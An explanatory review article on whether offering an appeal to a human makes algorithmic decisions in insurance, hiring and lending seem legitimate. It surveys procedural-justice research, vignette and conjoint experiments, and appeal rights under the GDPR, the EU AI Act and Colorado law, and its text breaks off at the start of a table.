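# Does the right to appeal to a human make algorithmic decisions seem legitimate?

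## Perceived legitimacy and how experiments measure it

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer programs to decide matters that affect people, such as which applicant gets a job or which insurance claims an insurer pays. Some programs make the decision alone, while others give a score or recommendation to an employee who decides. These programs make mistakes in individual cases, can reproduce bias in their training data, and are often hard to inspect, so organisations and lawmakers have added safeguards. One safeguard is the right to appeal, which lets a person who receives an unfavourable decision ask for a review, often by a human.

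Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, presented a set of similar cases to about 4,200 respondents in the United States to find out whether the offer of an appeal makes an algorithmic decision seem more legitimate, and how much of the damage from a bad outcome it offsets. In one case, an insurer uses a program to decide which claims to pay, and one of the program's inputs is a prediction of how likely the policyholder is to fight. A policyholder learns that her claim has been refused and that she can appeal to a review board. The offer may change how she, or someone who hears her story, judges the refusal, even before anyone has reviewed her file again or paid her anything.

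### What "legitimate" means in these studies

Researchers in this field mostly work from two definitions. The sociologist Mark Suchman (1995) described legitimacy as a general perception that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. By this definition, the policyholder finds the refusal legitimate if she thinks a proper insurer would handle claims this way. The psychologist Tom Tyler defines legitimacy more narrowly, as a felt obligation to comply with an authority regardless of personal gain. By his definition, she finds the refusal legitimate if she feels she ought to accept it. She could hold either view without the other. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, a companion study of government decisions, note that both definitions have a moral element.

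Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people judge a decision proper and acceptable, which is close to Suchman's definition of legitimacy. The measure in the insurance study is also close to that definition. Respondents moved a slider to show how far they agreed with the statement "This decision is legitimate." Because the statement doesn't define "legitimate," the researcher cannot tell whether a respondent took it to mean "lawful" or "right."

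Fairness and trust are related to legitimacy, but researchers measure them differently. According to Waldman and Martin, fairness measures cover how an organisation distributes outcomes, how it reaches them and how it treats people in the process, while trustworthiness measures cover ability, benevolence and integrity. The policyholder might agree that the program treated her the same as everyone else, which is one kind of fairness, and still think that a program should not decide claims. She might also trust her insurer in general but reject this decision.

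Willingness to deal with an organisation is different from believing that its decisions are legitimate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers whether they believed AI hiring to be legitimate and whether they intended to apply to employers that use it. The two answers were strongly correlated (0.65), but either one accounts for only a little over two fifths of the variation in the other. On five-point scales, belief in legitimacy averaged 2.85 and intention to apply 3.24, and 7.8% of respondents doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply. People need jobs, so an application doesn't show that the applicant considers AI hiring legitimate.

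Studies of fairness ratings, trust or behaviour therefore give only indirect evidence about legitimacy. An appeal could raise one of these without changing another. Studies also differ in what they ask people to judge. Martin and Waldman's respondents rated single decisions, whereas the job seekers judged AI hiring as a practice. Martin and Waldman also argue that decisions that seem illegitimate damage the whole firm's standing, but they take this link from earlier theory and did not test it in their surveys.

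These measures don't show whether the insurer is justified in refusing the claim, or in letting a program refuse it. Martin and Waldman say explicitly that they do not defend the practice or suggest that any safeguard makes it legitimate in a democratic society. People may see a process as more or less legitimate than it is. For example, a review board that upholds every refusal without reading the file might reassure policyholders. An audit that uncovers racial bias and leads the insurer to remove it might help thousands of claimants without improving survey ratings, because the claimants never hear of it.

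### Five safeguards and their legal bases

An *appeal* is a way for the affected person to make an organisation reconsider a decision it has already taken. The reviewer need not be human, and descriptions of appeals are often vague about this. Martin and Waldman told their respondents only of "a review board", but they call this an appeal to a human decision maker when they discuss their results. The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is clearer. Article 22 restricts significant decisions that a company makes by automated means alone. Where the company relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent to make such a decision, Article 22(3) gives that person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The human who intervenes acts for the company, so the article does not create an outside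 tribunal.

*Notice* means telling people that a computer program made the decision. An *audit* is a check of the system across many cases by an outside body, usually for bias. New York City's Local Law 144 requires both from employers who use the automated hiring tools it covers. Wang and colleagues point out that the notice must explain how a candidate can request an alternative process, but the city's implementing rules do not require the employer to provide one.

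*Human oversight* means that a person supervises the automated system without the people it affects having to ask. The EU's AI Act requires this for systems that it classes as high-risk, including certain recruitment tools. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26(2) requires employers who use them to assign staff to do so. Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026, after delays in preparing technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The National Law Review reported that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that fall under EU safety law, the amended Article 113 sets the start date at 2 August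 2028.

An *impact assessment* is an organisation's own study of an automated system's effects, for example on fairness and privacy. Article 35 of the GDPR, which already applies, requires an organisation to carry one out before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This includes systematic automated evaluation of people as a basis for significant decisions. The article does not require the organisation to publish the result. Most people whom an assessment protects will never know that it exists, unlike survey respondents who are asked to react to one.

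Colorado's legislature changed its mix of safeguards weeks before the original law was due to take effect. It replaced the 2024 AI Act and dropped the impact assessments the act would have required, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies on notice and a form of appeal. From 1 January 2027, a person who suffers an adverse outcome in a decision that a program materially influenced can request "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide so far as commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the program's output. A pending challenge by x.AI could delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused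 on Transparency* (2026).

The policyholder whose claim was refused may benefit little from this. The Colorado statute covers the handling of insurance claims, but a later section treats insurers subject to the state's separate law on insurance algorithms as already in compliance. Those insurers don't owe her a human review under the new act.

### How a factorial vignette survey works

A factorial vignette survey is an experiment made of very short stories. The researcher writes a template with gaps, a computer fills the gaps at random, and the respondent gives each finished story a single rating. Martin and Waldman's template begins with a program that makes a decision, and its gaps are filled with the following.

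| Gap in the story | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which ads a person sees; which songs an app suggests; whether a platform takes down a video; whom a company hires; which insurance claims an insurer pays |
| Outcome | Good or bad for the person (the insurer pays the claim in full, or does not pay) |
| Additional ground for the decision | The person's online activity; the day of the week; the person's race and ethnicity |
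| Safeguard | Notice; impact assessment; yearly outside audit for bias; a professional who oversees the decision; appeal to a review board |

These contents can be combined into 150 different stories. Each respondent rates 20 to 30 of them on a slider from −100 (strongly disagree that the decision is legitimate) to +100 (strongly agree), with the numbers hidden. For example, one story might involve a refused claim, a decision based partly on the day of the week, and an appeal, while the next might involve a playlist the listener enjoys and an audit.

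The survey is an experiment because it fills in the details of each story at random. In ordinary life, insurers that offer appeals probably differ from those that do not. They may be larger, more careful or more strictly regulated. In the survey, an appeal appears as often with a refused claim as with a paid one, and as often with race as with the day of the week. If stories with an appeal receive higher ratings on average, the appeal caused the difference, since nothing else differs systematically between them and the other stories. The format also makes it harder for respondents to present themselves favorably. People asked outright whether appeals matter will probably say yes, but their ratings of thirty stories in about ten minutes show how much weight they give an appeal alongside everything else.

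Martin and Waldman worried that one detail in a story could distract respondents from the others. For example, someone who has just read that an insurer used race might ignore the safeguard. They therefore ran nine surveys over four months. Some included only the decision in the story, while others added outcomes, grounds and safeguards in various combinations. In a separate test, 1,024 people rated how critical each type of decision is in a person's life or in society. They rated ads and music lowest and hiring and insurance highest. Martin and Waldman call decisions like hiring and insurance pivotal.

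The method has limitations. Respondents read about "a policy holder", not themselves, and lose nothing when the insurer refuses. They read one sentence about the appeal, but don't fill in forms, wait or receive a result. The number of ratings can also make the sample seem larger than it is. One of the nine surveys produced 15,000 ratings from 500 respondents.

### Reading a coefficient against its reference level

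To turn the ratings into results, researchers use regression, a statistical method that estimates how many points each feature adds to or subtracts from the average rating while the other features stay fixed. An invented survey shows how to read the output. Suppose every story concerns an insurance claim, the insurer either pays or refuses, and the policyholder hears of one of three safeguards: notice, an audit or an appeal. The regression gives:

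rating = 30 − 40 × refused + 2 × audit + 12 × appeal

Each word on the right equals 1 if the story contains that feature and 0 if it does not. For a paid claim with notice, every word equals 0, so the expected rating is 30. For a refused claim with notice, it is 30 − 40 = −10. For a refused claim with an appeal, it is 30 − 40 + 12 = 2, which is barely on the side of agreement and far below the rating for the paid claim.

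Notice has no number in the equation because it is the *reference level*, the safeguard with which the regression compares the others. The 12 beside "appeal" means that stories with an appeal score 12 points higher than stories with notice. Every story in this survey includes a safeguard, so the 12 can't be read as the difference between having an appeal and having no safeguard.

Suppose that stories which mention no safeguard score 8 points higher than the same stories with notice, perhaps because the notice reminds people that a machine was involved. A researcher who uses the stories with no safeguard as the reference level will report −8 for notice, −6 for the audit and +4 for the appeal. With notice as the reference level, the same answers give +2 for the audit and +12 for the appeal. Changing the reference level from notice to no safeguard therefore makes the audit appear harmful instead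 of mildly helpful and reduces the appeal's apparent benefit by two thirds.

This matters for the real study because notice is the reference level in every regression that Martin and Waldman report on safeguards. A positive coefficient for an appeal means that it did better than notice. A negative coefficient for an audit means that it did worse than notice, but not necessarily worse than no safeguard. To test an appeal against no safeguard, they compare average ratings from two separate surveys. This comparison is weaker because the surveys had different respondents. Random filling balances the stories within each survey, but it doesn't guarantee that the two groups of respondents were alike.

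The average effect can also be the same even when the effects on refused and paid claims differ. The 12-point average in the invented survey could mean that an appeal adds 12 points in every story. If half the stories are refusals, it could also mean that an appeal adds 24 points when the insurer refuses and nothing when it pays. These are very different results for the policyholder, and only an analysis that separates refused from paid claims can distinguish them.

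### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment asks respondents to choose between options instead of rating them. Wang and colleagues showed each job seeker pairs of hiring systems described by six randomly set attributes: who decides, how often the system wrongly rejects qualified applicants, and whether it offers an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, human re-review after a rejection, and an independent bias audit. Each job seeker saw eight pairs and chose the system they would prefer to face in each. Researchers usually summarise such choices with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the average change in the probability that respondents choose a system when one level of an attribute replaces the reference level, taken across all the random combinations of the other attributes. Suppose that human re-review has an AMCE of 0.10, with "not available" as the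 reference level. If half the systems offer re-review, respondents choose those systems 55% of the time and the others 45% of the time. The AMCE averages over how strongly people feel as well as which side they take, so a minority that cares intensely can outweigh a majority that leans slightly the other way. The 55% therefore doesn't show that 55% of people favour re-review.

The forced choice reveals trade-offs well, such as how much accuracy an applicant would give up for a human reviewer, but it is a weaker measure of legitimacy. A job seeker who finds both systems objectionable still has to pick one, so a feature can win many choices without making any system acceptable to her. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking how acceptable each system was, and the attributes ranked in a similar order. Another advantage of their design over the insurance stories is that respondents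 imagine being judged themselves, although they face no real application or rejection.

### Three positions on what an appeal does

Some argue that people who lose accept a decision more readily when they can contest it, because they value a fair process for its own sake. Others argue that the outcome and the grounds for the decision matter far more. Both sides can cite Martin and Waldman's central result, that an appeal narrows the gap in perceived legitimacy between bad and good outcomes but does not close it. A third group thinks that an appeal may make a bad system seem more legitimate than it is.

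## The case that an appeal earns acceptance from people who lose

Psychologists began studying reactions to unwelcome decisions long before computer programs decided insurance claims. They found that people judge a decision partly by how an authority reached it, so someone can lose and still accept the result. They call the perceived fairness of this process procedural justice. Those who expect an appeal to make algorithmic decisions more acceptable build on this research. They predict that the policyholder will object less to her refused claim if she can respond to the insurer and have someone review the decision, even if she never recovers any money.

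### From control to respect

The case builds on John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's 1975 research on settling disputes. They distinguished process control, the chance to present evidence before the decision, from decision control, a say in the decision itself. A litigant who calls witnesses has process control, while the judge keeps decision control. Thibaut and Walker argued that people want process control out of self-interest, because presenting their case improves their chance of winning. An appeal gives the policyholder process control late. The program refused her claim before she could present her case, and she can now present it to a review board, but the board still decides.

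Leventhal, Karuza and Fry (1980) drew up a longer list of what makes a procedure seem fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, summarise it as six criteria. The authority should act consistently, without self-interest and on accurate information. It should also give people opportunities to correct the decision, represent the interests of everyone concerned, and follow moral and ethical standards. Appeals bear most directly on the opportunity for correction, which they add and automation tends to remove. A program can easily treat identical files identically, but it has trouble correcting its decisions alone, because if it works from a wrong entry it will repeat the mistake every time someone runs it.

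Allan Lind and Tom Tyler (1988) doubted that self-interest fully explains why people want a hearing. Under their group value theory, people also want one because it shows that the authority regards them as full members of the group, whose views deserve attention. Rudeness or indifference hurts even when it causes no material loss. Tyler connected this to compliance, arguing that people who experience an authority as neutral, respectful and willing to listen come to feel that they ought to accept its decisions, which is how he defines legitimacy. The self-interest account stresses the errors an appeal corrects, while group value theory stresses the standing it confers. Later experiments try to separate these two reasons for valuing an appeal.

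These theorists all thought that outcomes mattered too. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, earlier studies had found that the fairness of the outcome matters more for people's satisfaction with the result, and the fairness of the procedure matters more for their opinion of the institution behind it. The policyholder with an appeal might stay just as unhappy about the money but think better of the insurer. The wording of a survey is therefore important, because respondents who take "This decision is legitimate" to be about the result should give the appeal less weight than those who take it to be about how the insurer behaves.

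### Voice before and after the decision

Robert Folger (1977) ran an early experiment on what researchers now call voice, the opportunity to tell a decision maker what one thinks. A decision maker divided earnings and at first gave the workers an unfairly small share. Some workers could say what division they considered fair, and others could not. Folger also varied whether the share stayed low or improved over successive rounds. Workers with a say judged their treatment fairer when their share was rising, which they could take as a sign that someone had listened. This left open whether voice has value by itself or only when it seems to influence the decision, and in some later studies having a say made people judge their treatment less fair.

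Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) ran an experiment that could distinguish these possibilities. They gave students a task and set a goal for how much work each had to do. One group could comment before the experimenter set the goal, another could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and a third could not comment at all. Students who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who commented too late gave it lower ratings, but still higher than those from students who could not comment. The students' sense of control explained only part of the benefit of commenting.

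This is the most useful result in the older literature for defenders of appeals, because an appeal also comes after the decision. Unlike the late comments in the experiment, an appeal can lead a review board to reverse a refusal, so people who value a hearing that cannot help them should also value an appeal. The comparison is limited, though, because the students had little at stake in a laboratory work goal and because they actually spoke, whereas a policyholder who has just opened the refusal letter has only read that she may appeal.

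*Action or opportunity*, a laboratory study of 100 undergraduates, varied whether students had an opportunity to voice their views and recorded whether they used it. Having the opportunity predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but using it did not. A right to appeal could therefore improve people's view of a decision even if most of them never use it.

An appeal may also oblige the organisation to give reasons. Bies reported in *Beyond 'Voice'* that a decision maker's justification affects judgments of fairness independently of voice. A review board that hears the policyholder and then explains its ruling would provide both voice and justification.

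### Why losers should gain more than winners

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed research on how outcome and procedure together affect people's reactions, covering 45 independent samples in settings that included layoffs, court arbitration, pay freezes and a smoking ban. The most common pattern was that fair procedure improved people's reactions most when the outcome was bad. People reacted worst when they had both a bad outcome and an unfair procedure.

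Some of the studies measured acceptance. Lind found the pattern among litigants deciding whether to accept an arbitration award, and among workers in Hong Kong and the United States deciding whether to follow a supervisor's recommendation. Other studies measured behaviour. Jerald Greenberg (1993) had 102 undergraduates do clerical work and underpaid some of them. He also varied how well he justified the pay and how considerately he delivered the news, then measured how much money they stole. The students stole most when he both underpaid them and treated them unfairly.

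One explanation is Folger's referent cognitions theory. A person resents a bad outcome when she can easily imagine a better one and thinks the procedure behind the actual outcome was unjustified. A policyholder may think, "If anyone had read my file, they would have paid." An appeal makes this thought harder to sustain, because someone will now read the file. A policyholder whose claim was paid in full has no better outcome to imagine, so she has little reason to examine the procedure. Self-interest leads to the same prediction. People can tolerate one loss if they expect to do well over time, and they treat procedures as stable guides to future decisions. If an insurer corrects its mistakes, a policyholder can expect better results on later claims.

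The prediction for appeals follows directly, and the invented survey from the previous section can express it. There, an appeal raised the average rating by 12 points compared with notice. Suppose that the benefit falls mainly on refused claims. Leaving out the audit, the equation becomes:

rating = 30 − 40 × refused + 4 × appeal + 16 × refused × appeal

The last term counts only when the insurer refuses the claim and also offers an appeal.

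| | Notice | Appeal | Benefit of the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim paid | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| Claim refused | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| Gap between paid and refused | 40 | 24 | |

If half the claims are refusals, the average benefit is still 12 points, but the gap between winners and losers has shrunk by 16 points, the size of the interaction. An appeal that added 12 points to every story would leave the gap at 40. People who hold this position therefore need evidence of a larger effect for refusals, not just a positive average effect. The gap doesn't have to close, since their view is that fair procedure only softens a loss.

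The evidence for the interaction is broad, but less exact than a reader might infer from the number 45. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis, which would have pooled the results into one estimate, because the studies measured such different reactions. Their review therefore shows how often the pattern appeared, but not how large it was. They also list studies with no interaction, including one that Walker and Thibaut published with colleagues in 1974, and a few in which the outcome mattered more when the procedure was fair. The rating scales could also account for part of the pattern. Winners who already give nearly the highest rating have little room to go higher, so a fair procedure will seem to have less effect on them.

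The closest thing to a direct test of an appeal in the older research is Cropanzano and Konovsky's (1995) survey of 204 employees of a pathology laboratory that had introduced drug testing. They examined six features of the policy, including advance notice, voice and a grievance procedure. As predicted, notice and voice mattered more to employees who thought a positive test would have more severe consequences. They did not find this interaction for the grievance procedure. Employees may still have valued the procedure regardless of how much they had to lose, and a single survey of this size could easily miss an interaction. Still, the claim that appeals help losers most is an extrapolation from the finding that voice does, and this study does not support it.

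Findings about supervisors and judges may not extend to programs. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on explanations of algorithmic decisions, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. People seemed to apply the same dimensions of justice to these decisions as to human ones. Because earlier work had found that people feel procedural concerns more strongly after a bad outcome, the researchers made every scenario end badly. That was sensible for a study of explanations, but without any winners the study cannot show whether losers care more about an algorithm's procedure than winners do.

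### The legal case for a second look

Legal scholars reach a similar conclusion from due process, the principle that an authority must hear people before or after it takes something important from them. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) argued that the United States should give people a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Europe already has such a right in Article 22 of the GDPR, but Kaminski and Urban called it "barely articulated" because the regulation gives so little detail on how a challenge should work. Deirdre Mulligan, Daniel Kluttz and Nitin Kohli (2019) wrote about professionals who use algorithmic tools. They saw contestability, the ability to question and challenge a system's output, as a way to keep decisions responsible. They also considered it central to the legal rights that let people access their data and learn how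 others make decisions about them.

Houston's school district used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and dismissed some of them partly on its scores. The company that built the system treated its methods as trade secrets, and twelve teachers and their union argued in court that they could not meaningfully challenge a dismissal whose basis they could not see. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, report that this argument succeeded, and they look to Australian administrative law for a better model. There, the government tells people how to seek a review of an adverse decision, and they can request a statement of the facts, evidence and reasons behind it. The agency usually reviews the decision first, and outside bodies may review it afterwards. A reviewer who examines the merits can make a fresh decision, whereas a court can only order the agency to decide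 again. Lyons and colleagues note a difficulty specific to algorithms, which is that an organisation may get the same answer if it sends the appeal back to the program.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) connects the legal argument most explicitly to perceived legitimacy. Abiri treats legitimacy as recognition, meaning that people subject to a power believe it is exercised rightfully. A system can be accurate, safe and even benevolent and still lack this recognition, and better performance will not fix that. Social media companies discovered this when users questioned their right to set the rules for public speech. Abiri proposes public rule-making and understandable reasons, but his most relevant proposal here is contestation, which he describes as "a credible second look".

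A credible appeal has three parts. First, people need a way to challenge important outcomes that is easy to find and use, with plain information and support. Second, a body they recognise as impartial needs to reconsider the decision. A company may use an internal unit if it keeps that unit structurally separate and lets people take the case further to an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Third, the reviewers must be able to reverse the decision, correct the record or compensate the person, and to change the rule when the same error recurs.

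Abiri also sets conditions for how appeals should work. The organisation should publish short deadlines, and its silence should not count as a refusal. Reviewers must have guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model when the case depends on it. They must respond to substantial points, and a public register should show appeals, results and any changes to the rules. The company should not be able to choose which cases the reviewers hear. If these conditions are not met, people learn that the process is only for show.

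Existing law meets only some of Abiri's conditions. The GDPR lets the company supply its own reviewer, while Colorado's statute at least requires a reviewer who can override the decision. Respondents in Martin and Waldman's study read nothing about the review board's independence, deadlines or powers, so the board in the stories could meet all of Abiri's conditions or none.

Abiri did not test any of these conditions. He relies on Tyler's psychology for the claim that people accept decisions they can question, so his argument is not separate evidence for it. His argument does make the position more precise by limiting it to well-designed appeals. A survey that finds little benefit from a vaguely described appeal does not refute that position. But if its defenders attribute every weak result to poor design, the position becomes impossible to test. They need to say in advance which features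 should matter, which they can do using Abiri's list.

People's experiences with appeals suggest that the features do matter. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West (2018) of 519 social media users. The 230 who had appealed against the removal of their posts complained of missing instructions, unanswered messages and no access to a human. Another 245 had not appealed, and some said they did not know how or did not expect a reply.

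### What a person needs to know to contest a decision

A person also needs grounds for an appeal. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an organisation revoke a decision. They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time, such as "Get one more internship". Recourse assumes that the rejection was correct, whereas a person who contests a decision claims that it was wrong.

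Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review, which must show a serious possibility of error, from the stronger evidence needed to overturn a decision. They adopt the lower standard, which suits an appeal because the purpose of the review is to find out whether there was an error.

Companies often explain algorithmic decisions with counterfactuals, statements of what would have changed the result. A bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $5,000 more. Such statements are easy to produce and understand, but many are true of any one decision, and the company usually picks which to disclose. The ones useful for an appeal tend to concern things that the person cannot change and that the company should not have considered. The insurer in the opening example could truthfully tell the policyholder that it would have paid if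 her documents had been more complete. It might also be true that it would have paid if the program had rated her more likely to fight. Only the second statement gives her a strong complaint, and the insurer has a strong reason not to mention it.

Checking every suspicion of discrimination soon takes many tests. A hiring program might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination on two yes-or-no characteristics therefore takes three tests, two that change one characteristic each and one that changes both. With n such characteristics it takes 2ⁿ − 1 tests, which is 31 for five characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

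Even the right counterfactual may not be enough. Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after employers screened applicants with personality tests. He would have needed to know that a better score would have got him an interview, and to show that his condition caused the low score but did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant with the same score might have none.

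Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, apply the higher standard and ask what should persuade an organisation, by its own principles, to reverse a decision. They prove that several common types of explanation, even when they conflict with sound human intuitions, show only that the model makes a mistake or an inaccurate estimate somewhere near the person's case, so the decision about her could still be right. They disagree with Huang and Grote less than it seems, since a nearby error may justify reviewing a decision without justifying its reversal. They also set aside discrimination, where a single counterfactual can be stronger evidence.

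Huang and Grote identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is an error in the person's file whose correction changes the decision. They give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. Showing Aisha her file would reveal the mistake directly, while a counterfactual might only happen to reveal it.

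An appeal also lets people present relevant evidence that the program never considered. If a program accuses a student of cheating, the student can produce dated drafts and handwritten notes. The program may have judged correctly from the submitted answers alone, but a fair decision has to take the drafts into account as well. An appeal to a human has a clear practical advantage here, because a person can consider evidence that the program has no field for.

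The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and other reasonable choices would have produced models that perform as well overall but treat some individuals differently. Suppose 100 such models assess the same loan application, and 70 refuse it while 30 approve it. Only one decision is correct given the applicant's data and the bank's tolerance for risk, so either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, and in general the minimum is the minority's share of the models. This assumes that her data are accurate and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. An applicant who knew about the split could fairly ask why the bank treated her refusal as settled.

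People can rarely discover any of this for themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues would let them see their data, submit new evidence, learn how much equally good models disagree about them, and test a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. They say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to this information. Huang and Grote also favour letting people query the model, and would add case workers who know what to ask, as a doctor asks about habits a patient would not have thought to mention. Queries have to be limited because repeated ones can expose other people's data or allow someone to copy the model. All of this costs money and may reveal business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues question whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it cannot give people enough support to contest it.

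## The case that outcomes and grounds matter more than procedure

Helping people contest decisions properly is expensive, and some researchers doubt that it would make people much more willing to accept them. They think people judge a decision mainly by whether it favours them, whether it is accurate and what it is based on. People may well like a fair procedure, but on this view it only slightly changes a judgment they have already made. The policyholder resents her refusal because she needs the money and because the insurer's program factored in how likely she was to fight, and mentioning a review board in the letter changes neither fact. Martin and Waldman's respondents rated decisions lower when they went against the person or drew on race, and other researchers have found similar reactions to courts, governments and algorithms.

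The boundary between grounds and procedure is unclear. Leventhal and colleagues included accurate information and ethical standards in their criteria for a fair procedure, so defenders of procedure can also cite some of the evidence about accuracy and racial bias. The disagreement about appeals is narrower and concerns how much a hearing or a review adds to perceived legitimacy once people know the result and the reasons for it.

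### Courts and governments

Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston (2013) found that Americans considered the Supreme Court less legitimate when they saw its rulings as ideologically far from their own views. This was true even though judges hear both sides and publish their reasons, which, according to procedural theory, should help people respect how a court reached a ruling they dislike. Alex Badas (2019) found a similar pattern in opinion polls from 1937, when President Franklin Roosevelt proposed adding justices to a Court that had struck down parts of his New Deal. People who disagreed with the Court's policies were more willing to support his plan. Polls alone can't show which attitude came first, since someone who already distrusts a court may be quicker to disagree with it.

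Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who wins. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) reports two survey experiments on political decisions. Respondents who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than those who had preferred something else.

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports 28 experiments in Sweden. Eighteen of the 27 in the main analysis used vignettes. In a typical one, subjects said whether they wanted their municipality to ban religious symbols in schools, then read that local politicians, expert officials or voters in a referendum had decided for or against a ban. The other nine took place in school classes. The researchers gave each class about $290 on average to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration,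 and randomly assigned how the class would decide.

Their main theoretical point is that a fairer procedure increases acceptance only if people notice that it is fairer and this perception then makes them more willing to accept the decision. The procedure's effect is the product of these two steps, so it will be small if either is weak. The outcome affects acceptance directly, and it also affects how fair the procedure seems, because losers find fault with procedures that winners consider fine.

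Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hearing raises people's rating of the procedure's fairness by 1 point, and that each point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.4 points. The hearing then adds 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 points of acceptance. Suppose also that winning raises acceptance by 2 points directly and perceived fairness by 1.5 points. Winning then adds 2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 2.6 points of acceptance, more than six times as much as the hearing. A researcher who only asks people how fair the procedure seemed could miss the effect of winning entirely. People who rate the procedure 5 points higher will be at least 2 points more accepting, but much of the difference in their fairness ratings may come from having won.

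Esaiasson and colleagues reproduced the usual findings of procedural research, including the link between perceived fairness and acceptance. But when they estimated all the steps together, people's acceptance of a decision depended mainly on how favourable the outcome was to them. They concluded that democratic governments can gain little acceptance for their policies by improving the procedures available to them.

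That conclusion concerns policies, which affect many people at once. Esaiasson and colleagues warn against generalising between policies and decisions about individuals, such as the refusal of a building permit or the refusal the policyholder received. But they add that many laboratory experiments on individual decisions also found outcome effects far larger than the procedural ones. The researchers who ran those experiments treated the outcome effects only as confirmation that their subjects had understood the result. The Swedish experiments are also limited because most of the subjects were high school students and none of the arrangements let them challenge a decision after losing. Two of the experiments did vary voice, by allowing or preventing discussion before the decision.

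### When an algorithm says no

An early experiment on algorithms compared how a personal loss and evidence of bias against groups affect perceived fairness. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm for awarding its Master qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker read how the organisation had built the algorithm and how often it made errors about different groups. In the biased version, the error rate was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for white workers and 14.1% for those in the category "other". In the unbiased version, every rate was between 6.2% and 6.5%. The workers then submitted their ID and were told whether they had passed or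 failed. These results were assigned at random, but the workers had reason to think they were real until the debriefing.

The analysis covered 579 workers, who rated the fairness of the process on a seven-point scale. Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points, and the biased error rates lowered it by 0.40. Adding the outcome to a model that already included bias explained a further 12% of the variation in ratings, whereas adding bias to a model that already included the outcome explained about 2% more. Even workers who had expected to fail gave lower ratings when they did.

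How the organisation had developed and used the algorithm made almost no difference to ratings on average. The descriptions varied who built the algorithm, whether it learned from data or followed experts' rules, whether the organisation published details, and whether staff then considered each decision case by case. Together these features explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Staff review, the feature closest to an appeal, raised ratings by a statistically insignificant 0.09 points. For an unbiased algorithm, the estimated effect of review was +0.22 points among workers who passed and −0.20 among those who failed. Procedural theory predicts the opposite pattern, with a larger benefit for those who fail, but the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance and may be due to chance.

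The study by Wang, Harper and Zhu doesn't establish that people care more about themselves than about discrimination. It tested only one set of biased error rates and didn't tell workers whether the errors helped or harmed the groups concerned. A worker who read that the algorithm often made mistakes about women couldn't tell whether it wrongly failed them or wrongly passed them. The researchers also suspected that workers hadn't believed the descriptions of how the algorithm was developed, or hadn't known how to interpret them. One participant wanted human oversight to make the process fairer, while another thought the process was reasonably fair because no Amazon employee could make an error.

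Procedure did affect how workers reacted to the bias. They reacted worse to biased error rates when the algorithm had been built by an outside company rather than the organisation's own staff. They also reacted worse when the organisation published details of how the algorithm worked, perhaps because openness led them to expect something better. So a procedural feature with no effect on average can still matter a good deal when combined with something else, such as bias.

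### Explanations and assurances

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested whether an explanation could soften an unwelcome result. They asked 929 people in Germany to try out what they described as an AI system that allocates work tasks, working-time models, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences for each, and the researchers randomly gave them either their preferred option or an alternative. Before the result, one group read a short summary of the factors the system had weighed, another read a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network, and a third was given no explanation.

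| Rating | Scale | Effect of a favourable outcome, in points |
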